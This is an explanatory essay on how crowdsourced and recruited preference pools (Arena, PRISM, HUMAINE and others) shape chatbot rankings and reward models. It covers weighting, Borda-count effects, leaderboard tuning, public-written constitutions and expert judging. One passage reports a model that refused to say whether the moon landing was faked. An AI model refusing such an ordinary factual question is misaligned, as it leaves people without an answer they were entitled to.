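| HUMAINE | Age, ethnicity, politics, country | People who never join Prolific |
| Community Alignment | Age, gender, ethnicity, education | People who wouldn't do paid labelling |

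Arena's public records also include the time of each vote and the type of task, as Moondra and colleagues note, but the language is the only information they contain about the voter. Weighting by language would stop English speakers from dominating the ranking. Researchers would need to know which languages the target population uses with chatbots. They would also have to assume that the Poles who vote on Arena have the same tastes as other Poles who use chatbots, which is doubtful if Arena attracts enthusiasts everywhere.

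Researchers could also weight Arena's votes by topic. Coding and mathematics are more than three times as common there as on ChatGPT, so each vote on those subjects would get a weight of about 0.3. The ranking would then better reflect how models handle the questions people usually ask, but it would not correct for who asks them. Programmers may want different things from a recipe than other people do. compar:IA could similarly give less weight to school subjects, which are overrepresented in its votes, but it has no more information about its voters than Arena does.

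Scale AI could weight Showdown's votes by age. Only 7.4% of Showdown's users are 55 or over. If the target were a population in which 35% are that old, each older user would count 4.7 times and each younger one 0.7 times. Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, and these would reduce 100,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 47,000. That is still a large sample, but PRISM, with 1,500 people, could tolerate much less of this loss. Size therefore helps with weighting, because a large pool will contain enough people from small groups. But weighting Showdown by age would still leave a pool of people who signed up to work on AI.

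Weighting usually has less to correct in recruited samples. HUMAINE already weights by age, ethnicity and politics, and Community Alignment's balanced subset is close to its targets on several traits. The harder problem is that everyone in PRISM and HUMAINE chose to join Prolific. The Ipsos vaccine survey recruited by writing to random addresses, which reached some people who would never have signed up by themselves. None of the six pools recruited that way.

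It is also unclear which traits researchers should weight by. Party and past vote predict a presidential vote very well, but nobody has found traits that predict chatbot preferences as well. In HUMAINE, information about the voter barely improved predictions of which model they would choose. Weighting by traits that predict so little will usually change a ranking only slightly, which is reassuring if the pool is skewed only on those traits. But the pool may also be skewed on a trait nobody recorded, so a small change doesn't show that the pool is sound. Familiarity with AI, which PRISM recorded, is a promising trait to weight by, and researchers could estimate how common it is from a national survey.

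The most direct check would be to show a random sample of the public the same pairs of answers that volunteers have judged. If 1,000 people each judged one pair of answers from the same two models, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, small enough to detect an 8-point bias. The difference between the two groups could then serve as a correction, as the 2020 election results did for Metrick and Wang. The correction might not apply to other models, because volunteers who overrate one model for its code could underrate another for its emoji. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the check as new models appeared.

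## Whose preferences a model learns from a mixed pool

Even if a developer recruited and weighted its voters so that they matched the target population exactly, it would still have to turn their votes into a single reward model. That model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who voted, so its scores can't suit everyone when voters want different things.

### Pooled votes become a Borda count

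*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the voter's income. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against each other possible answer.

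Training under the Bradley–Terry model raises an answer's score if it wins more often than predicted and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores settle when each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, so the answer that wins most often overall gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, evenly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

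Take a prompt with two possible answers, one blunt and one gentle. Compared with the gentle answer, the blunt one gives 60% of people an extra benefit of 1 and costs the other 40% a benefit of 5. Everyone votes for the answer that is better for them. The blunt answer wins 60% of the votes, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. But its average benefit is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

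Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring answer, so if 60% of voters prefer blunt answers and 40% don't, the model can end up giving blunt answers to nearly everyone.

A representative pool would have the same problem. In the earlier example with 80% technical users, the pool had the wrong mix of people, and weighting could correct it. Here the 60–40 split is the true split in the population, so neither a random sample nor perfect weights would change the result.

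The votes also don't show how much the minority loses. If each of them lost only 0.5 from the blunt answer, its average benefit would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.4, but everyone would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their votes leads the chatbot to mention the grants less. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

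Real voters are less decisive than the ones in the blunt-and-gentle example, so their votes carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefits as the scores. People who gain 1 from the blunt answer then choose it 73% of the time, and people who lose 5 choose it less than 1% of the time. The blunt answer's share of the votes falls to 44%, and the gentle answer wins. But once people reject an answer every time, a larger loss has no further effect on the votes.

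Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooled votes do rank answers by average benefit. Roughly, people's opinions must be spread around the average in the same way for every answer. This may hold for small differences in taste, but it fails when one answer divides people sharply and the other doesn't.

With three or more answers, the pooled score can even go against the majority. In a version of the example with a rambling answer added, the 60% rank the answers blunt, gentle, rambling, while the 40% rank them gentle, rambling, blunt.

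| Answer | Share against blunt | Share against gentle | Share against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle answer now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer the blunt one. The result depends on which answers a developer includes, even with the same voters. Ranking answers by their average also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the gentle one, the gentle answer's average would fall to 40% and the blunt one would win.

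Asking for ratings instead of votes would supply the missing information, because a model trained to predict ratings learns their average. PRISM collects ratings with a slider. But people use sliders differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

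### What Arena's data does to a model

The Borda result is theoretical. The best-known experiment on training with Arena's data is in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena contests. The rest came from a private collection of examples covering instructions, languages, mathematics and code. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test set of difficult questions that Arena's users had asked. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

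| Training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If human voters had produced these win rates, the gain would equal about 200 Elo points.

Arena replied that they hadn't. The test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so Arena says it provides no evidence about gains on the live site. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank different companies' models correctly and still exaggerate how much a model gains from training on similar questions. However, Arena offered no experiment showing that such training wouldn't affect human votes.

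The experiment also can't separate the effect of the voters' tastes from the effect of their prompts. A model trained on Arena's prompts should do better on more of them, whoever judges the answers. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the models didn't become more knowledgeable, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of whether they became more helpful in conversation. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to train models on the same prompts and answers with votes from different people.

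When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the version on LMArena's leaderboard, which is based on human votes, was not the one the public could download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version. Willison also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that it had been relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

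This is good evidence that a developer can raise a model's Arena ranking by tuning it for human preference. Neither statement explains what Meta changed or what data it used, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and the changes might have pleased people everywhere or mainly the kind of people who vote on Arena. Zuckerberg also had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his company's public model did less well.

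A developer can fit a model to Arena's voters without training on their votes, by testing many versions on the site and releasing the one that does best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models there before Llama 4's release. Arena says it is good to help companies find their best models. It calculates that picking the luckiest of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage from luck fades as new votes arrive. But a version that wins because it suits the site's voters will keep its advantage there, whether or not other people like it.

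### Training on one group's feedback

Few experiments train models on feedback from different groups and compare the results. PRISM's test of small groups choosing for others used finished models instead of training new ones. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* comes closer to the experiment that Arena's critics would need. It found that models trained on women's feedback gave less toxic answers. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated answers from the same set, mostly about gender, so differences in what people asked can't explain the results. The researchers also used the same number of ratings from each group.

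The effects were small, about three to five percentage points. They were consistent with the ratings, in which men had judged answers from the same set to be less toxic than women did. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores may be closer to one group's judgments of toxicity than another's. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models differ than that one of them is better.

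How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, training on the average rating for each answer reduced it by 0.229, and training on the majority verdict reduced it by only 0.158. Averages and majority verdicts both leave one label per answer, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap between them. If two people find an answer mildly offensive and a third finds it appalling, the third person's reaction affects the average but not the majority verdict. Majority voting has the same problem when 60% of voters outvote a minority that stands to lose much more.

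Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative group produces a better model. They borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery within quotas. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's participants to match US adults on seven traits, including religion, education and marital status. They then trained Llama models on preferences taken from the ratings of this panel, all 1,394 usable participants, or PRISM's census-matched American sample of 230. A fourth version used everyone but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

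GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on for an earlier project. With the largest Llama model, the panel's version beat the version trained on everyone 61.8% of the time and the American sample's version 57.6%. The weighted version beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

Sana and colleagues attribute the gain to the panel's representativeness, but their results fit this explanation poorly. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, yet the panel did better than an all-US sample. The weighted version's result is also puzzling. They prove that its training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so if representativeness produced the gain, weighting should have worked about as well as a typical panel.

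Repetition is another possible cause. All the models received the same amount of training, so the model trained on the panel's small dataset saw each pair of answers about 20 times, while the model trained on the full dataset saw each pair twice. The researchers retrained the panel and American versions for fewer steps, so that they changed about as much as the others. The models still ranked in the same order, so repetition is a less likely explanation, but the experiment used only one panel. Training on many panels, and on random groups of 145 that don't match the population, would show how much of the gain comes from matching the population.

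Trained reward models also reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared their scores with people's opinions on controversial topics and found a poor match for several demographic groups. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences didn't fully solve the problem. However, the opinions reflected in the scores may not come from the voters, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

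### Keeping disagreement visible

A reward model can detect disagreement among voters even if nobody recorded who they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some people had voted for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one, and hid from the model which votes were which.

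An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at picking helpful answers to harmless questions fell by only two points. In the earlier example, the blunt answer's wide range would show the developer that it divides people, but not which people are on each side. Always choosing by the worst case would also let a few unusual voters veto an answer.

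A leaderboard can serve more than one group of users, because it has room for several models near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with six models. Sixty percent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. But the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are the three models the minority likes least.

The paper proposes a rule called local stability to prevent this. For any k, no more than 1/k of users may prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in it. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the one-third allowed for a top three. Moving f into third place solves the problem.

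Pooled votes aren't enough to apply this rule. The paper describes a second population that gives the same results for every pair of models, but in which each person's favourite is already among a, b and c. To tell the two populations apart, a site needs several comparisons from the same person, and more of them as the list gets longer. It doesn't need to know anyone's age, country or politics. Arena's 2025 release would be hard to use for this because it identifies voters only within a session.

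The mathematical guarantee is also loose. When the method chooses a fixed list of k models, at most about 19/k of users will prefer a model left off the list. For a top ten, that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In simulations based on Arena's data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule.

Khalaf and colleagues study maximal lotteries, which give each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn at random with these probabilities will win at least half the time, on average, against any rival. If one model beats every other, it gets 100%. If the models beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, they share the probability. Adding a near-copy of a model doesn't take probability away from its competitors, so a company gains nothing by submitting many similar versions to the site.

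A maximal lottery needs only pooled votes, but it can be extremely sensitive to who cast them. In the researchers' example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. All these preferences are 80–20. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get almost half each.

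Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust version of the lottery, which makes the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. On Arena's votes, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one split the probability among Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust version requires a group label for each vote, and the researchers used the language of the prompt. Some of the differences between language groups were based on only a handful of votes. A service that can already identify a user's language could also skip the lottery and use the ranking for that language.

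### Answers fitted to the individual

In the blunt-and-gentle example, no single answer suits everyone. The table shows what people would get on average, compared with giving everyone the gentle answer.

| Method | What it needs to know about voters | Answers people get | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model or maximal lottery | Nothing | Blunt for everyone | −1.4 |
| Robust lottery | Each voter's group | Blunt or gentle, at random | −0.7 |
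| Averaged ratings | How strongly each person feels, on a shared scale | Gentle for everyone | 0 |
| Personalised answers | Each user's own preferences | Blunt for 60%, gentle for 40% | +0.6 |

Personalised answers do best because nobody has to accept someone else's favourite. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much real users might gain from personalisation. They had used Arena's votes to estimate how widely tastes vary, for instance over tables and emoji. They used these estimates to simulate 1,000 users and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts. They then predicted how often a user would prefer a chosen answer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the best single model on average.

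Choosing the best answer to each prompt for an average user won 54% of the time. Choosing for the particular user as well raised this to 65%. Having Gemini answer ten times and picking the answer that suited the user best achieved about two-thirds of that gain without the other nine models.

A service would have to learn people's tastes first. In the simulation, its win rate rose from 53% with no information about a user to 60% after 40 comparisons. Describing the user's tastes to Gemini in up to four short instructions was cheaper, and the resulting answers won 68% of the time. They won only 49% of the time when the researchers scored them by an average user's tastes, so a ranking based on pooled votes would show no benefit from the instructions. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from the instructions, and the estimates don't distinguish working links from broken ones.

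No real person judged any of these personalised answers. The results also depend on the assumption that a user who likes tables today will like them next week. Arena links too few votes to the same person to test this, but each of Community Alignment's labellers made enough comparisons for a first attempt.

Fitting answers to people's tastes could make the answers worse in other ways. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena's voters give no weight to accuracy, as scored by an AI judge, although the judge's mistakes may explain some of this. The models that suited individual users best averaged 63 on an index of ability tests, compared with 70 for Gemini. A service that learns only from a user's votes could give some people less accurate answers in a style they enjoy.

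## Users, the public or experts: which population a pool should stand for

None of the six pools is a random sample, so the table's last column is an estimate based on how people joined and who they are.

| Pool | How people came to take part | Pay | What is known about them | Who is missing | Whom the pool most plausibly stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visited a public website | None, but free use of models | Language of the prompt | People who don't hear of the site or don't care to vote | People who like comparing AI models |
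| compar:IA | Visited a French government website, often in a class or workshop | None | Language of the prompt | Many people with weak digital skills | French-speaking students and people curious about AI |
| SEAL Showdown | Accepted a comparison while using Scale AI's chat app | None for votes, but free use of models | Age, country, education, profession | People who wouldn't sign up for AI training work | Young, well-educated chatbot users |
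| PRISM | Joined a study on Prolific | £9 an hour | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, familiarity with AI | People who never join Prolific, and nearly all of Asia | English speakers who take online studies, mostly in Western countries |
| HUMAINE | Joined a study on Prolific, which had a target for each group | £9 an hour | Age, ethnicity, politics, country | People who never join Prolific | British and American adults who are at ease online |
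| Community Alignment | Took a job with a data-labelling company | $28 to $90 an hour | Age, gender, ethnicity, education | People who wouldn't do paid labelling or don't know English | Users of generative AI in five countries, in the balanced subset |

PRISM's lack of participants in India is a serious gap if the dataset is meant to represent the world's chatbot users, but it doesn't matter if the dataset is meant to represent the British public.

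### The case for users

One argument for a pool that stands for users is that a chatbot's answers affect them more directly than they affect non-users. A student who gets a muddled explanation of photosynthesis, for example, may fail a test. Users also judge answers to their own questions, and the sender of a letter to a landlord is best placed to say whether it sounds right for that landlord. A leaderboard is also meant to help people choose a model, which non-users don't need to do.

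To build a pool on this basis, a researcher has to know who the users are. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% of whom use chatbots. The table estimates the users' age mix by combining the survey results with the approximate ages of American adults.

| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of chatbot users | Share of daily users |
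|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 27% | 26% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 61% | 41% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 42% | 21% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 23% | 11% | 7% |

People aged 50 and over make up 47% of adults but about 32% of chatbot users. HUMAINE weights its votes to match the whole adult population, so it gives older Americans roughly one and a half times the influence they would have in a pool of users.

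The choice of population probably has a modest effect on a ranking. Suppose that 55% of people under 50 prefer model A to model B, and 45% of those 50 and over do. A wins 50.3% of votes if the pool matches all adults and 51.8% if the pool matches users, a difference of about 10 Elo points.

Counting messages instead of people makes a bigger difference. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer accounts by OpenAI's economists and outside researchers, found that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of adults' messages (discussed by the Harvard economist David Deming, one of the researchers, in Harvard Gazette's *The fear*, 2025). On SEAL Showdown, people aged 18 to 24 make up 23% of users. Showdown's pool is therefore young compared with the adult population but may be old compared with ChatGPT's traffic. A developer should count messages if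 it wants to improve the average answer, or people if it wants to please the average customer.

Users also differ from one company to another. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Half of American adults live in households that earn $100,000 or more, compared with 60% of weekly ChatGPT users, 80% of weekly Claude users and 37% of weekly Meta AI users. The Claude figure comes from only 201 people, but its margin of error, about five points, is too small to explain the gap. A pool that matched Claude's users would therefore represent Meta AI's users poorly.

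Some apparent flaws in the pools look smaller if the pools are meant to represent AI users. Participants in SEAL Showdown and Community Alignment are more educated than the general public, but so are AI users. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, an analysis of a US Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults, found that AI use rises strongly with education and income.

Arena's mix of languages is harder to excuse. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. English's share was similar on Arena, at 52.5% of the 2025 release, but the next most common languages there were Polish, Russian and Chinese. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, which explains part of the difference but not the prominence of Polish.

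Users are also not necessarily enthusiasts. In Pew Research Center's survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over). A site that attracts AI enthusiasts therefore can't be assumed to represent AI users.

The main weakness of a pool of users is that it leaves out people who stay away because today's chatbots don't suit them. In early 2023, about 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically male names. By July 2025, 52% had typically female names, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Among OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89% identified as male, which looks extreme today but was not far from the share among ChatGPT's users at the time. A developer that matched its pool to those users would have learned mostly what men preferred just before millions of women joined.

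Researchers can at least keep the target population up to date. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is the first wave of a monthly poll that uses a panel recruited from random addresses. An arena that recorded its voters' ages could reweight its ranking every month to match the ages of AI users in the poll.

### The case for the public

Who counts as a user is unclear. Pew Research Center found that 49% of Americans ever use chatbots, while Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. The weekly figure may be higher because Ipsos asked about "AI services", a broader category than chatbots, and 47% of the Gemini users in its poll see AI summaries in search results. According to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, 60% of adults read such summaries, so at least 11% read AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

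Other people are affected without seeing a chatbot's answer. A recruiter's chatbot may summarise a job application badly, and the applicant will never know. A campaign may use AI to write a different leaflet for every street. The applicant and the people who get the leaflets have a stake in how AI behaves, but no pool of users is designed to include them. Their interests can also conflict with those of the users, in these cases the recruiter and the campaign, who may be happy with the results.

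This is the strongest reason to ask the public, and it applies mainly to the rules AI should follow. Someone who has never written code can't usefully choose between two Python scripts, but can have a view on whether AI should write targeted political messages. Researchers have asked people about such rules in two experiments.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on rules that members of the public had written. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model compare answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model's choices then do the job of people's votes in training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they wrote the public version:

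1. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted participants by their votes into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.
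5. The researchers multiplied the share of the first group that agreed with a statement by the share of the second group that agreed. They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. They reworded these as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Multiplying the shares penalises statements that one group dislikes. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 82% of the smaller group agree with one statement, and 100% and 63% agree with another. Both have about 87% support overall, but the first scores 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723, while the second scores 0.63 and fails.

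*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring only partly addresses this objection, because it protects only minorities large and united enough to form one of the two groups. If wheelchair users made up 2% of each group, their disagreement would hardly change a score. The participants did approve a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, and Anthropic's constitution has no direct counterpart to it.

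The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

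Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness they favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution by 22 Elo points, or about 53 votes in 100, which was only just statistically significant. The raters were paid workers hired through the data company Surge AI, not the people who had written the rules, so the test doesn't show whether those who wrote the rules liked the result.

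The public model's answers to political questions matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's rules while matching the public's opinions less closely. The claim that a model represents people is unclear unless it specifies whether that means sharing their opinions or behaving as they want.

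The sample left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends. The researchers screened them out because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. But this excluded the people least familiar with AI, whose absence from other pools is the main reason for asking the public. The survey company's tools also didn't let the researchers match participants on race.

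### OpenAI's public input on its rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US.

Participants, who didn't read the Spec itself, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI wrote three of the answers to cover different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o, much as Community Alignment combined varied answers with a default one.

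OpenAI then gave GPT-5 Thinking the Spec and had it rank the same answers by those rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the two.

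OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent.

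OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified rules that people had already agreed with, while others changed a principle. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules that take priority over others. The exercise led to edits in a rulebook, whereas Huang and colleagues trained a new model. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

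The two experiments had different results on how divided people are. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, with the share of "agree" votes typically about 75 percentage points higher than the share of "disagree" votes. But nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be impartial and still argue over whether a particular answer about immigration is impartial. OpenAI asked about particular answers, and people disagreed on the subjects where one would expect them to. Neither experiment asked people to choose between conflicting rules, such as protecting free expression and protecting children, although most hard cases involve such a choice.

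### The case for experts

The members of a pool can all be wrong about the same fact, however well they represent users or the public. In one Arena contest, the voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan holds as much as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117. A larger or more representative pool might vote differently, but the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote.

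The cake pan example comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI argues that voters skim for about two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emoji, but it reports no measurement of how long voters spend.

If every vote had named a winner, picking winners at random would have contradicted about 50% of them. Taken literally, Surge AI's result would mean that Arena votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 check, in which experts agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of contests, or with HUMAINE's finding that crowds mostly reward substance.

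Part of the gap may come from the lopsided match-ups in the 2024 check. Surge AI may also have counted a tie as a disagreement. Its own staff did the review, and the company doesn't explain in its post how they chose the votes or whether they knew which answer had won. Surge AI supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits if those developers stop trusting volunteers. The examples convincingly show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but the 52% figure is poor evidence of how often this happens.

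Surge AI has since launched its own leaderboard, Antidote, on which experts judge answers in their own fields. They reuse prompts they sent to a chatbot weeks earlier, and often know how things turned out. They can spend hours on one answer, running the code and checking the citations. In one case, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience followed an answer's links to medical papers and found that the papers had nothing to do with its claims, an error that hardly any ordinary user would have caught.

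The launch post doesn't give the number of experts or how often they agree with one another, and the company would obviously benefit if people believed that good evaluation requires paid experts. The method still deserves attention, especially the delay. A user who asks how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years may enjoy a confident plan more than being told it is impossible, but would probably judge the plan differently after following it. An arena could easily test this by asking volunteers to vote again a month later.

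One of Surge AI's examples also makes the distinction between experts and users less clear. Someone who worked in Latham, New York, asked where to live nearby, and one model invented most of the restaurants it recommended. The rater caught this because they lived in the area rather than because of a professional qualification.

Relying on professionals changes the questions as well as the judges. In SEAL Showdown's data, Gu and colleagues found that healthcare professionals asked 11% of the questions about health but only 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue. Legal professionals asked 1.5% of the questions about visas and citizenship. If lawyers graded only prompts from their own past, the leaderboard would include many prompts about contracts and few of the questions immigrants ask. To cover those questions, lawyers would have to judge other people's prompts too, which would give up one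 of Antidote's main advantages.

Arena also has an expert ranking, which LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes as using only the hardest prompts from expert users. The voters are still volunteers, but the ranking covers a narrower set of questions. However, a difficult question is weak evidence that the person asking it can check the answer, because a student can paste in an exam problem without understanding it.

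### Different judges for different questions

Much of the disagreement about whom to ask disappears when the question is more specific. Suppose someone who feels better asks a chatbot whether to stop taking antidepressants. A psychiatrist should judge whether the answer is right about withdrawal, and the patient should judge whether it is clear and kind. The public should judge whether a chatbot should give such advice at all or insist that the person see a doctor, since a mistake also affects relatives and health services. An ordinary preference vote combines these judgments into a single choice, so a patient may correctly pick out the kinder answer without realizing that it is unsafe.

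People often ask chatbots both questions of fact and questions of taste. According to the Harvard Gazette, about 24% of ChatGPT messages by July 2025 were requests for information, where accuracy matters most. Another 24% were requests for help with writing, which depends more on taste, and about 29% were requests for practical guidance, which usually involves both.

Surge AI claims that its experts also have better taste. It describes models that crowd four metaphors into five sentences, and says a high-school student might call this great writing. If the student wants a birthday poem today and likes the metaphors, it is hard to see why a professional editor's vote should count, even though the editor may well predict what will bore the student in ten years.

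Even when each judge has a separate task, the results must be combined into one ranking or reward model. If a developer averages experts' scores with users' votes, an answer with a dangerous error can still score well because users like its style. Having experts remove false answers first and letting users choose among the rest would be safer, but too slow and expensive for most prompts. Developers could save the experts for subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medical advice, which 20% of American adults seek from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center.

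The public and experts can also disagree. People's disagreements with OpenAI's rules were partly about whether a chatbot should criticize pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If a majority wanted a chatbot to treat a false theory as an open question, a developer could reasonably follow their preference on how politely to discuss the theory, but not on whether it is true.

The conflict between users and the public is harder to resolve, because more expertise won't settle it. A campaign manager may prefer the model that writes the most persuasive message for each voter, while the voters would rather not be targeted. OpenAI noted that its participants judged single prompts and didn't necessarily consider wider effects, such as political persuasion on a massive scale. It left its own staff to weigh those effects.
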